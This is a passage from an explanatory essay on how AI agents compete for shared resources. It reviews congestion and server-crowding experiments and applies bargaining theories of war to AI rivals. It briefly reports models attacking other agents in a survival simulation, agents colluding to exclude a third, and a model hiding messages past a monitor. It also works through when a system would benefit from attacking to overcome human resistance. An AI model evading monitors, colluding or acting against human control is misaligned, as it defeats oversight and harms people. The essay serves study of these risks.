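This policy is a strong baseline because average demand equals capacity and no agent relies on a forecast, so the agents cannot all act on the same wrong one. However, it leaves the place empty in about 30 per cent of rounds. Agents that took turns would avoid both overloads and waste, but they would need some way to agree on an order.

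Random choice works less well if the agents' choices are linked. For N agents that each request with probability p, the variance of total demand, which measures how widely it swings around its average, is:

Variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same. If four agents share two places and each requests a place half the time, 31.25 per cent of rounds are overloaded when they choose independently and 50 per cent when they always choose the same. In the second case, all four agents request a place in every overloaded round.

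Wider swings in demand do not always make overloads more frequent. With seven agents, two places and a request rate of 2/7, overloads occur in about 32 per cent of rounds if the agents choose independently and 29 per cent if they all make the same choice, although every overload then involves all seven agents.

### Seven small models and the capacity ratio

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026), the physicist Neil Johnson had seven agents compete for one to six places. The agents used old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device without an internet connection.

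Each round had four steps:

1. The model read a list of how many agents had made requests in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4", and gave a probability for each possible next number.
2. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit. The agents themselves knew neither the capacity nor the size of the group.
3. The agent's *disposition*, a number between 0 and 1, determined how far it followed this forecast. If the forecast gave a 70 per cent chance of room, an agent with disposition 1 requested with probability 0.7, and one with disposition 0 did the opposite and requested with probability 0.3.
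4. An agent won the round if it requested and there was room, or if it held back and there was an overload.

Johnson compared five kinds of group. The simplest consisted of identical agents that made requests at random. The others added a mixture of different models, learning that let dispositions change over time, or both. In the most complex kind, agents could also join others with similar dispositions. Each experiment with a mixture of models ran for 500 rounds and had 20 repetitions.

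When there were fewer than four places, the simplest group had the fewest overloads. Identical agents that learned had the most, because all seven could drift towards the same disposition and then act the same way. With four or more places, mixed groups that learned had the fewest overloads, almost zero. This change in which group did best occurred at a capacity ratio of about 0.5, including in groups of 11 and 15.

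Forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were two places. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither, which limited how many moved together. When places were plentiful, forming groups made overloads slightly more common. Johnson programmed the grouping rule, so the experiment does not show that language models would form such groups on their own.

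The comparison also favours the simplest group, because its agents were given the correct request rate, which is the capacity divided by the number of agents. The other groups had neither the capacity nor the number of agents. The simplest group's success under scarcity is therefore at least as much evidence for the value of knowing the capacity as for any harm from intelligence.

The crossover may also have a simple explanation. The table compares seven agents that use the correct rate with seven that ignore the capacity and toss a fair coin. The values in both columns are calculated, not experimental.

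| Places for seven agents | Overloads at the correct rate | Overloads with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between three and four places, as Johnson's results do. With one place, his group-forming agents overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the 94 per cent expected from coin flips. They also kept making about three or four requests per round when capacity rose. Much of the crossover could therefore come from agents that request a place about half the time, whatever the capacity. Such agents rarely overload six places, but they leave two or three of them empty.

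Johnson reports that some agents did well while the group failed. When the resource had only one place, agents in the group-forming population that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of rounds, but holding back during an overload counts as a win. The resource was overloaded in all but 8.5 per cent of rounds, so these agents seldom got it, and about 90 per cent or more of their wins came from correctly predicting an overload and staying away.

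### Larger and smaller commercial models

Mori and Johnson used commercial models and told the agents the capacity and the size of the group. They did 43 runs, each with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds. They showed the agents attendance in the last five to ten rounds and instructed them to win as often as possible.

With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 per cent. If each agent independently requested a place at random half the time, overloads would occur in 31.25 per cent of rounds. In this case, that is also the random policy that wins most often on average, so the agents' worse results cannot be explained merely by their pursuing a different aim.

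The evidence for a gap between larger and smaller models is much weaker than the evidence for a gap between both and the baseline. Mori and Johnson gave many agents personalities, which may have differed between the two sets of runs. The way they added randomness may also have differed; in some runs, they reversed 15 per cent of decisions. They report no margins of error.

Personality had a very large effect. With three agents and one place, all running on the larger models, the results were:

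| Personality of all three agents | Overloads |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

A modest difference in the mixture of personalities could therefore account for the 19-point gap between larger and smaller models.

The paper's classification of agents is also hard to reconcile with an overload rate of 72.5 per cent, if both describe the same runs. In one set of runs with larger models in groups of four, it places 19 of the 20 agents in a class whose members made a request during an overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. But two places are overloaded only when at least three of the four agents request one, so at that overload rate the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds.

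Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models do worse because they find similar patterns in the recent history and so act together, but this cannot be the whole explanation. An overload takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds mean an average of at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, requests per round, which is more than the two places available. The agents must have asked too often, and perhaps also at the same times.

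In the personality runs, excessive requests seem to have mattered more than synchronisation. The agents' choices from round to round were nearly uncorrelated, even among the optimists. Three independent agents that each requested the resource 80 per cent of the time would overload it in about 90 per cent of rounds. Agents can therefore crowd a resource because each requests it too often, even if nothing synchronises them.

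### Good news that leaves a server idle

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to the work of real AI systems. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. The smaller server could always take two jobs per round. The larger one was unavailable at first, then recovered and could take six. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed the larger server as unavailable after it recovered.

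The agents first had to discover how the server could recover. In one set of runs, explaining this in 69 words cut the share of deadlines that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed from 60.9 to 6.8 per cent. A reminder of the existing rules, similar in length, cut it only to 51.6 per cent.

Agents that were more willing to explore did not always complete more jobs. In one test, 12 agents had to choose a server while the report still showed the larger one as down. When given the explanation and a detailed report, 99 per cent of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried the larger server, and they completed an average of 6.1 of the eight possible jobs. Luna agents completed 7.5, because only 58 per cent tried the larger server and the rest used the smaller one.

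The researchers then told agents, correctly, that a job had succeeded on the larger server. Nine agents remained, with one round left and room for eight jobs across the two servers. In all 24 runs in which Haiku agents had both this information and the explanation, all nine chose the larger server. In each run, six jobs succeeded, three failed, and the smaller server went unused.

If each agent had chosen the larger server independently with probability 0.74, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average. Spreading out was also in the agents' own interests. If an agent's eight rivals all chose the larger server, it would have a two-in-three chance of getting a place there and would be certain of one at the smaller server.

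The agents did not know that only nine remained, but this does not seem to explain their mistake. When Ezaki and colleagues told them, Haiku still chose the larger server every time, and the information had no effect on Luna on average.

None of the five models compared reached 7.40 jobs after receiving the news. Haiku, Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. Sol and Opus used more reasoning than the others but still crowded the larger server.

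### Different numbers for different agents

The agents could not see one another's choices, so they were not copying one another. They received identical information and responded to it in the same way. To test this explanation, the researchers included a random number between 0 and 1 in the information, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

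| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents made 160 of 216 requests to the larger server when they shared a number and 158 when they did not, so Sol's overall preference barely changed. But whole groups chose the same server when their agents shared a number, whereas with different numbers the same mix of choices occurred within each group and more jobs succeeded. This is the best evidence in these studies that similarity itself causes crowding.

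Sol seems to have used the number as a threshold. In an earlier test, it never chose the smaller server when the number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. Haiku ignored the number, so developers cannot assume that a small difference between agents will make them behave differently.

Clear rules worked for some models. When the instructions assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one, Sol and Haiku followed them exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A partial rule that left the other agents free to choose helped Haiku but reduced Luna's total from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of those agents also chose the smaller server.

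Crowding also does no harm if the favourite server has room. The number of jobs lost when everyone chooses the larger server is:

Jobs lost = min(n, h × (a + b)) − min(n, h × a)

Here n is the number of jobs, h is the number of rounds left, and a and b are the capacities of the larger and smaller servers. With nine jobs, one round and capacities of six and two, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss falls to zero if there are six jobs instead of nine, or if there is a second round. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly in every case the researchers tried.

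If a coding assistant and a route planner run on the same model and read the same notice that a cheap data centre has reopened, both may send their work there at once and crowd the server. This can happen without hostility between them or a common goal. A delay of a few minutes might not matter to either, but it could if it caused a missed deadline.

### Whether stronger models think more alike

A group that mixes models may spread out better across the servers. If seven of the nine agents ran on Haiku and two on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and each behaved as it did in the five-model comparison, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average, more than a group running on either model alone did. Mixing Haiku with Sol or Opus would not help, because all three almost always chose the same server after the news.

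Two studies from 2025 suggest that such similarities between models grow with ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. The measure excludes questions that both models got right, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. More accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying design.

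*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure, which also adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found a strong link between models' ability and their similarity. Question difficulty explained little of this link, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture may not be enough to make models more varied.

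Both studies concern answers to test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may converge on the more plausible mistakes. Sharing these mistakes does not establish that models would choose the same server or make requests at the same moment. The four similar models in the 2026 server experiment provide more direct evidence, but they come from only two companies and faced only one kind of choice.

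Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) tested coordination in the benchmark *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* by having copies of the same model play games once, without communicating. The agents knew that the other players ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 matching a Nash equilibrium of the game.

Among 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, size did not predict success. Most models did reasonably well in two-player games where both players gain by making the same choice. Games that reward different choices were the hardest, and several models scored below −0.5 in them. Copies of the same model reasoned alike and made the same choice when they needed to make different ones.

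The two strongest models in the benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium score in nearly all the two-player games. This counts against a general rule that more capable models coordinate worse. It is unclear how copies of the same model made different choices. Sinishaw and colleagues call the copies Players 1 and 2, and such labels could help a model break the tie, as different numbers helped Sol. But they also say the agents had no player index to use.

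The benchmark did not include these two models in its games for four to six agents because of the cost. One of those games, a congestion game, is the closest to the El Farol problem. Two other models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored about 0.5 in it when agents had two possible actions, but slightly below zero when they had three. The benchmark therefore shows little about how the strongest models behave in larger groups.

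Thinking alike can help when agents need to show the same restraint. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and act selfishly, both bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, for a profit of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they get the same shares and each makes 0.9.

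Two agents learned to bid low over repeated games, but their instructions had explained the benefit of doing so and advised them to signal cooperation. When told to maximise their profit in the current round only, agents bid selfishly. The result shows that language models can cooperate over a scarce resource when their instructions encourage it, but not that they will do so unprompted.

A developer could also coordinate the copies of its own model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a few AI providers that each advise many clients and try to maximise their clients' total payoff. In one prisoner's dilemma, a provider that advises 90 per cent of clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet one another. The other provider tells its clients to defect, and they do better on average. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that clients always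 follow the advice. Shaki and colleagues note that developers usually train today's models to help each user separately.

### Agents with different jobs

In most of these experiments, as in most of the reinforcement learning experiments, all the agents started with the same task rather than in different niches.

One test in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, is a partial exception. Five agents provided different services (images, text, video, code and voice) and shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, an agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server cut every allocation:

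Units received = units requested × (20 ÷ total requests)²

The five agents face a prisoner's dilemma. If all of them request 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 8 while the others stay at 4, it receives about 5.6 and the others about 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each receives 2.

The agents asked for too much under all three versions of their instructions, and did so most when told to put their own work first. Telling them to put the server's limit first reduced the problem but did not end it, even though they received a report on allocations and cuts after every round. The test had only three repetitions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

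This over-requesting has a different cause from the crowding in the server experiment. Here each agent gained by asking for more, whereas each Haiku agent there would have done better by choosing differently. Variety among agents might fix the crowding but not the over-requesting, which needs quotas, prices or some other limit.

The five jobs differed mainly in name and in how the researchers scored the work. Every agent needed the same resource, and more of it always improved its score. Huang and colleagues therefore built complete overlap into the test, and they did not vary the agents' ability. The result supports the claim that specialists can overload a resource they share, but the study did not test whether becoming more capable leads them to share it.

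In another test, three agents with identical jobs queued for one processor, which had only enough cheap hours for two of them to finish. An agent that had completed a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and both finished while the second did not. The agents' instructions did not mention alliances, though the rules made one profitable. Charging $80 for each move led to fewer such failures.

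### Attacking and sharing when supplies run out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The agents use up energy as they act and die when it runs out. They can share energy, or kill another agent and take what it has. The instructions describe these options but do not tell the agents to survive.

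In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more available. Waiting used 1 unit per step and moving used 2, so an attack could delay the attacker's death but not prevent it. The second column of results comes from trials in which the agent was also told, in one extra sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Same test, described as a game |
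|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of the standard trials. Masumori and Ikegami write that only larger models became aggressive, but their table does not support this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in the standard trials.

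The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model and version. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. So few trials cannot give reliable rates, but they show that models facing the same shortage with the same instructions can respond in opposite ways, so scarcity alone did not determine whether the agents fought.

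## When competition over resources turns into conflict

Political scientists have long tried to explain why states, too, compete constantly but go to war only occasionally. Their explanations focus on what stops rivals from reaching or keeping an agreement, and many of the same obstacles could arise between AI systems.

### The case that conflict is inevitable

The strongest argument that competition leads to conflict starts with open-ended goals. Suppose Bostrom's π calculator has a rival whose goal is to compute as many digits as possible of the mathematical constant e. Neither will ever have enough processors, and neither can use a processor the other holds. Each can also predict that the other would take every processor if it could. On this view, any peace between them is temporary, and each should eliminate the other as soon as it has a good chance of succeeding. Some people call this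 kind of conflict among many systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI) an "AGI battle royale".

The prospect of new rivals gives a system more reason to attack early. Suppose a system has a 4 per cent chance of overcoming human resistance this year and would then have to defeat nine equally strong systems, which gives it an overall chance of 0.4 per cent. If it waits a year, its chance of overcoming human resistance doubles to 8 per cent, but there are now 30 systems in all, so its overall chance falls to about 0.27 per cent. It would do better to attack at once, even though it would be very unlikely to succeed. Even an updated version of the same system could be a rival if the update changed its goal.

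A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer, suggests that a superintelligent system would destroy a rival before it became a threat, so people might first notice a war between AI systems when advanced systems suddenly fail without explanation. But software fails for many ordinary reasons, so such failures would be weak evidence of a war.

The argument applies only to systems with open-ended goals, and even for the π system it shows only that having everything would be best. Suppose the π system would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a tenth of all processors and leave the rest to the winner. On average, the π system would end up with 54 per cent of the original processors and its rival with 36 per cent. Both would do better by agreeing to a 60–40 split. Anyone who claims that war is inevitable must explain why the two systems could not make or keep such an agreement.

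### Why rivals usually do better by dividing the prize

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the central puzzle about war as why it happens even though fighting is costly, which means there should be some settlement that both sides prefer. In his basic model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, and if they fight, the winner takes the whole prize.

Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting would cost each side 0.15. A can expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75. In general, where p is A's chance of winning and the two costs are c with a subscript for each side, both prefer peace if:

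p − c<sub>A</sub> < A's share < p + c<sub>B</sub>

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.30. Unequal strength does not narrow it. If A's chance of winning were 0.7, the range would run from 0.55 to 0.85. But a change in strength can put an existing division outside the range. If A held half the prize when its chance rose to 0.7, it would rather fight than keep that share, and B would do better to give up a little more than to fight.

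The model expresses costs as a fraction of the prize's value. If an attack costs each side $15 million, that is 0.15 of a prize worth $100 million but only 0.015 of one worth $1 billion. In the second case, the range shrinks to 0.585–0.615. Rivals therefore have less room for error when fighting costs little relative to the prize.

The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory that both sides could in principle agree on. Neither side can prefer gambling for the whole prize to taking a guaranteed share with the same average value. The prize must be divisible, or one side must be able to compensate the other. Even then, private information or an inability to make binding promises can prevent a settlement.

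### When each side knows something the other does not

Rivals may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.6. If each expects to lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the resource by fighting, A will not accept less than 0.60 of it and B will not accept less than 0.45. These minimum shares add up to 1.05, so no division satisfies both.

They may also agree on each side's chance of winning but be unsure how much fighting would cost the other. In the earlier case, A wins with probability 0.6. Suppose A can make one final demand and knows that fighting would cost B either 0.15 or 0.35, but not which. B will accept a demand of up to 0.75 if its cost is 0.15 and up to 0.95 if its cost is 0.35. A is sure to get 0.75 if it demands that much, while a demand of 0.95 leads either to 0.95 or to a fight worth 0.45 to A. The larger demand gives A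 more on average if A thinks the higher cost is more than 60 per cent likely. At 70 per cent, A expects 0.80 from the larger demand and accepts a 30 per cent risk of a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

A could ask B how much it would lose by fighting, but B would give the lower figure whether or not it was true. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such warnings because they expected Russia to bluff. States can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that this works partly because it creates a real risk of war.

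Sometimes a side cannot reveal its strength without losing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining its plans, because that would have reduced its chance of winning. An AI system that had found a flaw in a rival's security would face the same problem, because the rival could fix the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

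Learning more about an opponent does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that many civil wars continue long after both sides have learned what the other can do. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims. In such cases, the sides may fight because neither can rely on the other's promises about the future.

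### Why uneven growth makes promises hard to keep

Suppose the route planner and the coding assistant share a data centre whose computing power is worth 1 per period. Each could try to shut the other out permanently, and no outside authority would stop it. A fight would destroy a tenth of the computing power's value in every period afterwards. The assistant would win a fight today with probability 0.3, but an upgrade will raise this to 0.6 from the next period onwards.

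Suppose a reward one period away is worth 0.9 of an immediate one. All computing power from now on is then worth 10. If the planner fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3. If it waits, the assistant can offer it at most the current period's computing power, worth 1. After the upgrade, the assistant could get 5.4 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, which leaves at most 4.6 for the planner. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.14 to the planner, which is less than 6.3, so it fights.

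Both would do better if the assistant could credibly promise to leave the planner 65 per cent of the computing power forever. The planner would get 6.5 and the assistant 3.5, compared with the 2.7 the assistant can expect from a fight today. But after the upgrade, the assistant could get more by breaking the promise, so the planner attacks now, even though it knows exactly what the assistant wants and does not expect to be attacked. Fearon explains that a declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

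Powell gives a general condition under which such agreements fail:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

- B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future.
- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the growing side and the declining side could each secure by fighting at time t.
- δ is the weight each side gives to a reward one period away.

The left side measures how quickly the growing competitor gains strength. The right side is the surplus the two competitors could share by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.16 and the right side is 10 − (2.7 + 6.3) = 1.

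For sides that care almost as much about the future as the present, the condition for a single lasting shift becomes much simpler. If Δ is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys, the declining side fights when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

| Share destroyed by fighting | Rise that leads to an early fight |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than about 5 percentage points |
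| 10% | More than about 11 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 percentage points |
| 30% | More than about 43 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

The danger of conflict comes from one system becoming more capable faster than the other. If the planner and the assistant both became ten times more capable and their chances of winning stayed the same, neither would have a reason to fight early.

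Slower change can also help prevent conflict. If the assistant's chance of winning rose by 0.05 in each of six periods instead of jumping by 0.3, the assistant could let the planner keep all the computing power for the first four periods and most of it for the next two. The planner could then get up to about 7.05 from peace, more than the 6.3 it could expect from fighting.

This remedy works less well for systems that plan further ahead. If a reward one period away counts for 0.99 instead of 0.9, all future computing power is worth 100. The planner can expect 63 from an early fight and at most about 49 from permanent peace, even with the gradual rise, because the concessions in the first few periods are too small to make up for what it would lose later by keeping the peace. Ten per cent growth in the supply of computing power each period would have the same effect on a planner that used the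 original weight, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A growing supply can therefore increase the incentive to fight over future computing power, even if it relieves a shortage today.

An advantage to striking first can also undermine peace. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first, but only 0.4 if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by fighting. A would then need at least 0.65 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and B would need at least 0.45. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case, and thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of stable agreements and make other problems worse.

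The burden of defence in peacetime may also lead to conflict. Suppose two equally strong systems each receive half the computing power but must use 0.2 per period on defence, which leaves each with 0.3. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the computing power and end the need for defence, each could expect 0.45 per period from fighting. Powell identifies this burden as a separate cause of war. The systems would do best to disarm and keep 0.5 each, but each would then have to trust the other not to attack.

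### Prizes that are hard to divide or make their owner stronger

Only one system may be able to hold the top administrator account on a shared machine. Fearon accepts that such an indivisible prize could in principle lead to war, but thinks rivals can usually get round the problem by taking turns, paying compensation or drawing lots. Mafia bosses apparently drew lots to allocate construction contracts.

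Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win the account in a fight with probability 0.6, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds. A would then expect 0.6 instead of the 0.45 it would expect from fighting, and B would expect 0.4 instead of 0.25. The lottery fails only if the loser can refuse the result. A cloud company that controls the account could easily enforce the result, but two systems with no common authority might not be able to.

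Some resources also give whoever holds them an advantage in future bargaining. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which refused partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Both sides suffered heavy losses in the war that followed. Resources such as computing power also give this kind of advantage, because a system that gains processors may use them to become better at gaining more.

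Fearon's analysis suggests that conceding resources to a rival is dangerous mainly when even the smallest possible concession would make the rival much stronger. Rivals can transfer processor time an hour at a time and stop if the balance of power shifts too much. A data centre's grid connection, or an account that can lock everyone else out, is harder to hand over in small steps.

### Trade and what it does not protect

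Trade gives rivals another reason to avoid conflict. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the coding assistant can check ten programs or plan ten routes, while the route planner can check one program or plan four routes. If the assistant plans ten routes itself, it gives up checking ten programs. It could instead check five programs for the planner in exchange for ten routes. The planner would spend two and a half hours on those routes, in which it could have checked only 2.5 programs itself. Both gain from the exchange, and the assistant loses a useful supplier if it destroys the planner.

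However, this calculation assumes that each system has its own hour of processor time. If both can run on the same processor, the assistant's owner can get ten routes from an hour, while the planner's owner can get only four. The assistant's owner can therefore afford to pay more for the hour, and competition may push its price above what the planner's work is worth. Comparative advantage ensures that the planner's owner has something to sell, but the price may not cover the planner's costs. Similarly, horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but on many farms their work was no longer worth the land needed to feed them.

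Who owns the processor then matters. If the planner's owner also owns the processor, it can rent the processor to the assistant's owner and profit from the change, even though the planner stops running. If nobody can enforce ownership, the assistant or its owner may take the processor. Trade is therefore a stronger reason for peace when the supplier has skills or connections that the buyer cannot seize or replace than when the supplier's most valuable possession is hardware that works equally well for anyone.

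### Rivals that meet in several markets

Companies that compete in one place often depend on each other elsewhere, as SpaceX and Anthropic do when one rents processors to the other. In 1990, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed when contact in several markets makes companies compete less fiercely. Suppose two companies have a truce in each of two markets. In the first, a company that breaks the truce gains 4 now but loses 6 later when its rival retaliates. In the second, it gains 5 and loses only 4, so a truce in that market alone would collapse. But if breaking either truce leads to retaliation in both markets, a company that cheats in both gains 9 and loses 10, so both truces can survive.

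Contact helps when restraint is easy to maintain in one market and difficult in another. If cheating brought a gain of 5 and a loss of 4 in each market, cheating in both would gain 10 and lose 8, so linking the markets would change nothing. Bernheim and Whinston showed that contact makes no difference when the firms and markets are identical and costs per unit are constant.

Companies may avoid conflict by colluding at other people's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 9 per cent at stations that had competitors, and by 28 per cent in markets with two stations. The researchers who studied these markets did not observe an agreement, but the pattern suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

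AI systems or their owners could similarly cooperate to keep newcomers away from a scarce resource, as two agents shut out a third in Huang and colleagues' queue experiment. Collusion may also be hard to detect. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one language model had to hide a message to another inside ordinary text. GPT-4 got its message past a monitoring system 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the much weaker GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. All three models are old, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of what models can do now.

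### What AI systems might do better or worse than states

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, draws on international relations and machine learning. States are a useful comparison because no world government can make them keep their promises. Most AI systems today work under authorities that can enforce rules. A company can divide processors between its own systems, a cloud provider can enforce quotas, and a court can award damages for sabotage. These authorities make rivals' promises more credible, but they offer less protection when the rivals are in hostile countries or when nobody can trace an attack.

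Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes ways advanced systems could reach agreements without such an authority. A system could let a rival inspect copies of it to see what it is committed to doing. If full disclosure would reveal a weakness, the inspecting copies could pass on only the information needed for a settlement. Two systems could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This would solve the planner's problem in the data-centre example, because the assistant could bind itself before the upgrade.

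Software also has some advantages over people in keeping promises. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could commit to erasing information after an inspection, while a human inspector cannot choose to forget. Two copies of the same model might also cooperate because each predicts that the other will make the same choice, but this similarity can also lead them to crowd onto the same resources.

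So far, these methods are mostly theoretical. An inspector who can read a neural network's parameters may still not know what it will do, and a developer might show the inspector one system and run another. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular result could help detect such a switch. Clifton also expects difficulties early in AGI development. Systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build trustworthy successors, and a developer that takes time to make its system more transparent may fall behind.

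Perfectly binding promises would not prevent every fight, because rivals can commit to incompatible demands. In the earlier example, A would win the prize with probability 0.6. Suppose A must commit to demanding either 0.5 or 0.7, and B to demanding either 0.3 or 0.5, without knowing the other's choice. They fight if the demands add up to more than 1, and otherwise each gets what it demanded.

A is guaranteed 0.5 if it makes the smaller demand. With the larger one, it gets 0.7 if B is modest and 0.45 from a fight if B is not. The larger demand is therefore better on average if A thinks B is more than 20 per cent likely to be modest. The same calculation applies to B, so if each thinks the other is even 25 per cent likely to be modest, both make the larger demand and they fight.

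Clifton suggests conditional commitments as a partial remedy. Each side could commit to its demand but agree to a second round of bargaining if the demands clash. Another proposal, surrogate goals, would reduce the damage done when threats are carried out. A system would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, as seriously as a threat to something its owner values, so a rival could bargain with the harmless threat instead.

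Automatic commitments can also be dangerous when the information behind them is wrong. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to ensure a nuclear response if an attack disabled its leaders. In 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to intervene but trusted the system. Hammond and colleagues note that a threat may be more believable when people cannot cancel it, which gives its owner a reason to remove people from the decision.

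Training might even make systems willing to accept losses to harm a rival. Clifton warns that if developers select systems by their performance relative to opponents, a system can benefit from giving up some of its own reward to reduce an opponent's by more. The Neural MMO contest that awarded points for defeating other teams created this kind of incentive. A system that treats harming others as an end in itself loses less by fighting, so it will accept a narrower range of settlements.

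The experimental evidence on language models is limited. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even from a neutral start. The military setting may have encouraged this, so the result is weak evidence about systems that share a data centre. In another 2024 test, called GovSim, groups of models shared fish, pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. This shows that the models managed shared resources poorly, but not that they came into conflict over them.

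### Where the risk of conflict is highest

The bargaining models imply that some resources are more dangerous to compete for than others. The predictions in the table are deduced from these models, and nobody has yet tested them on AI systems with different jobs. They assume that the resource is scarce and that no outside authority can reliably enforce an agreement.

| Resource | Why rivals might settle or fight | Expected risk |
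|---|---|---|
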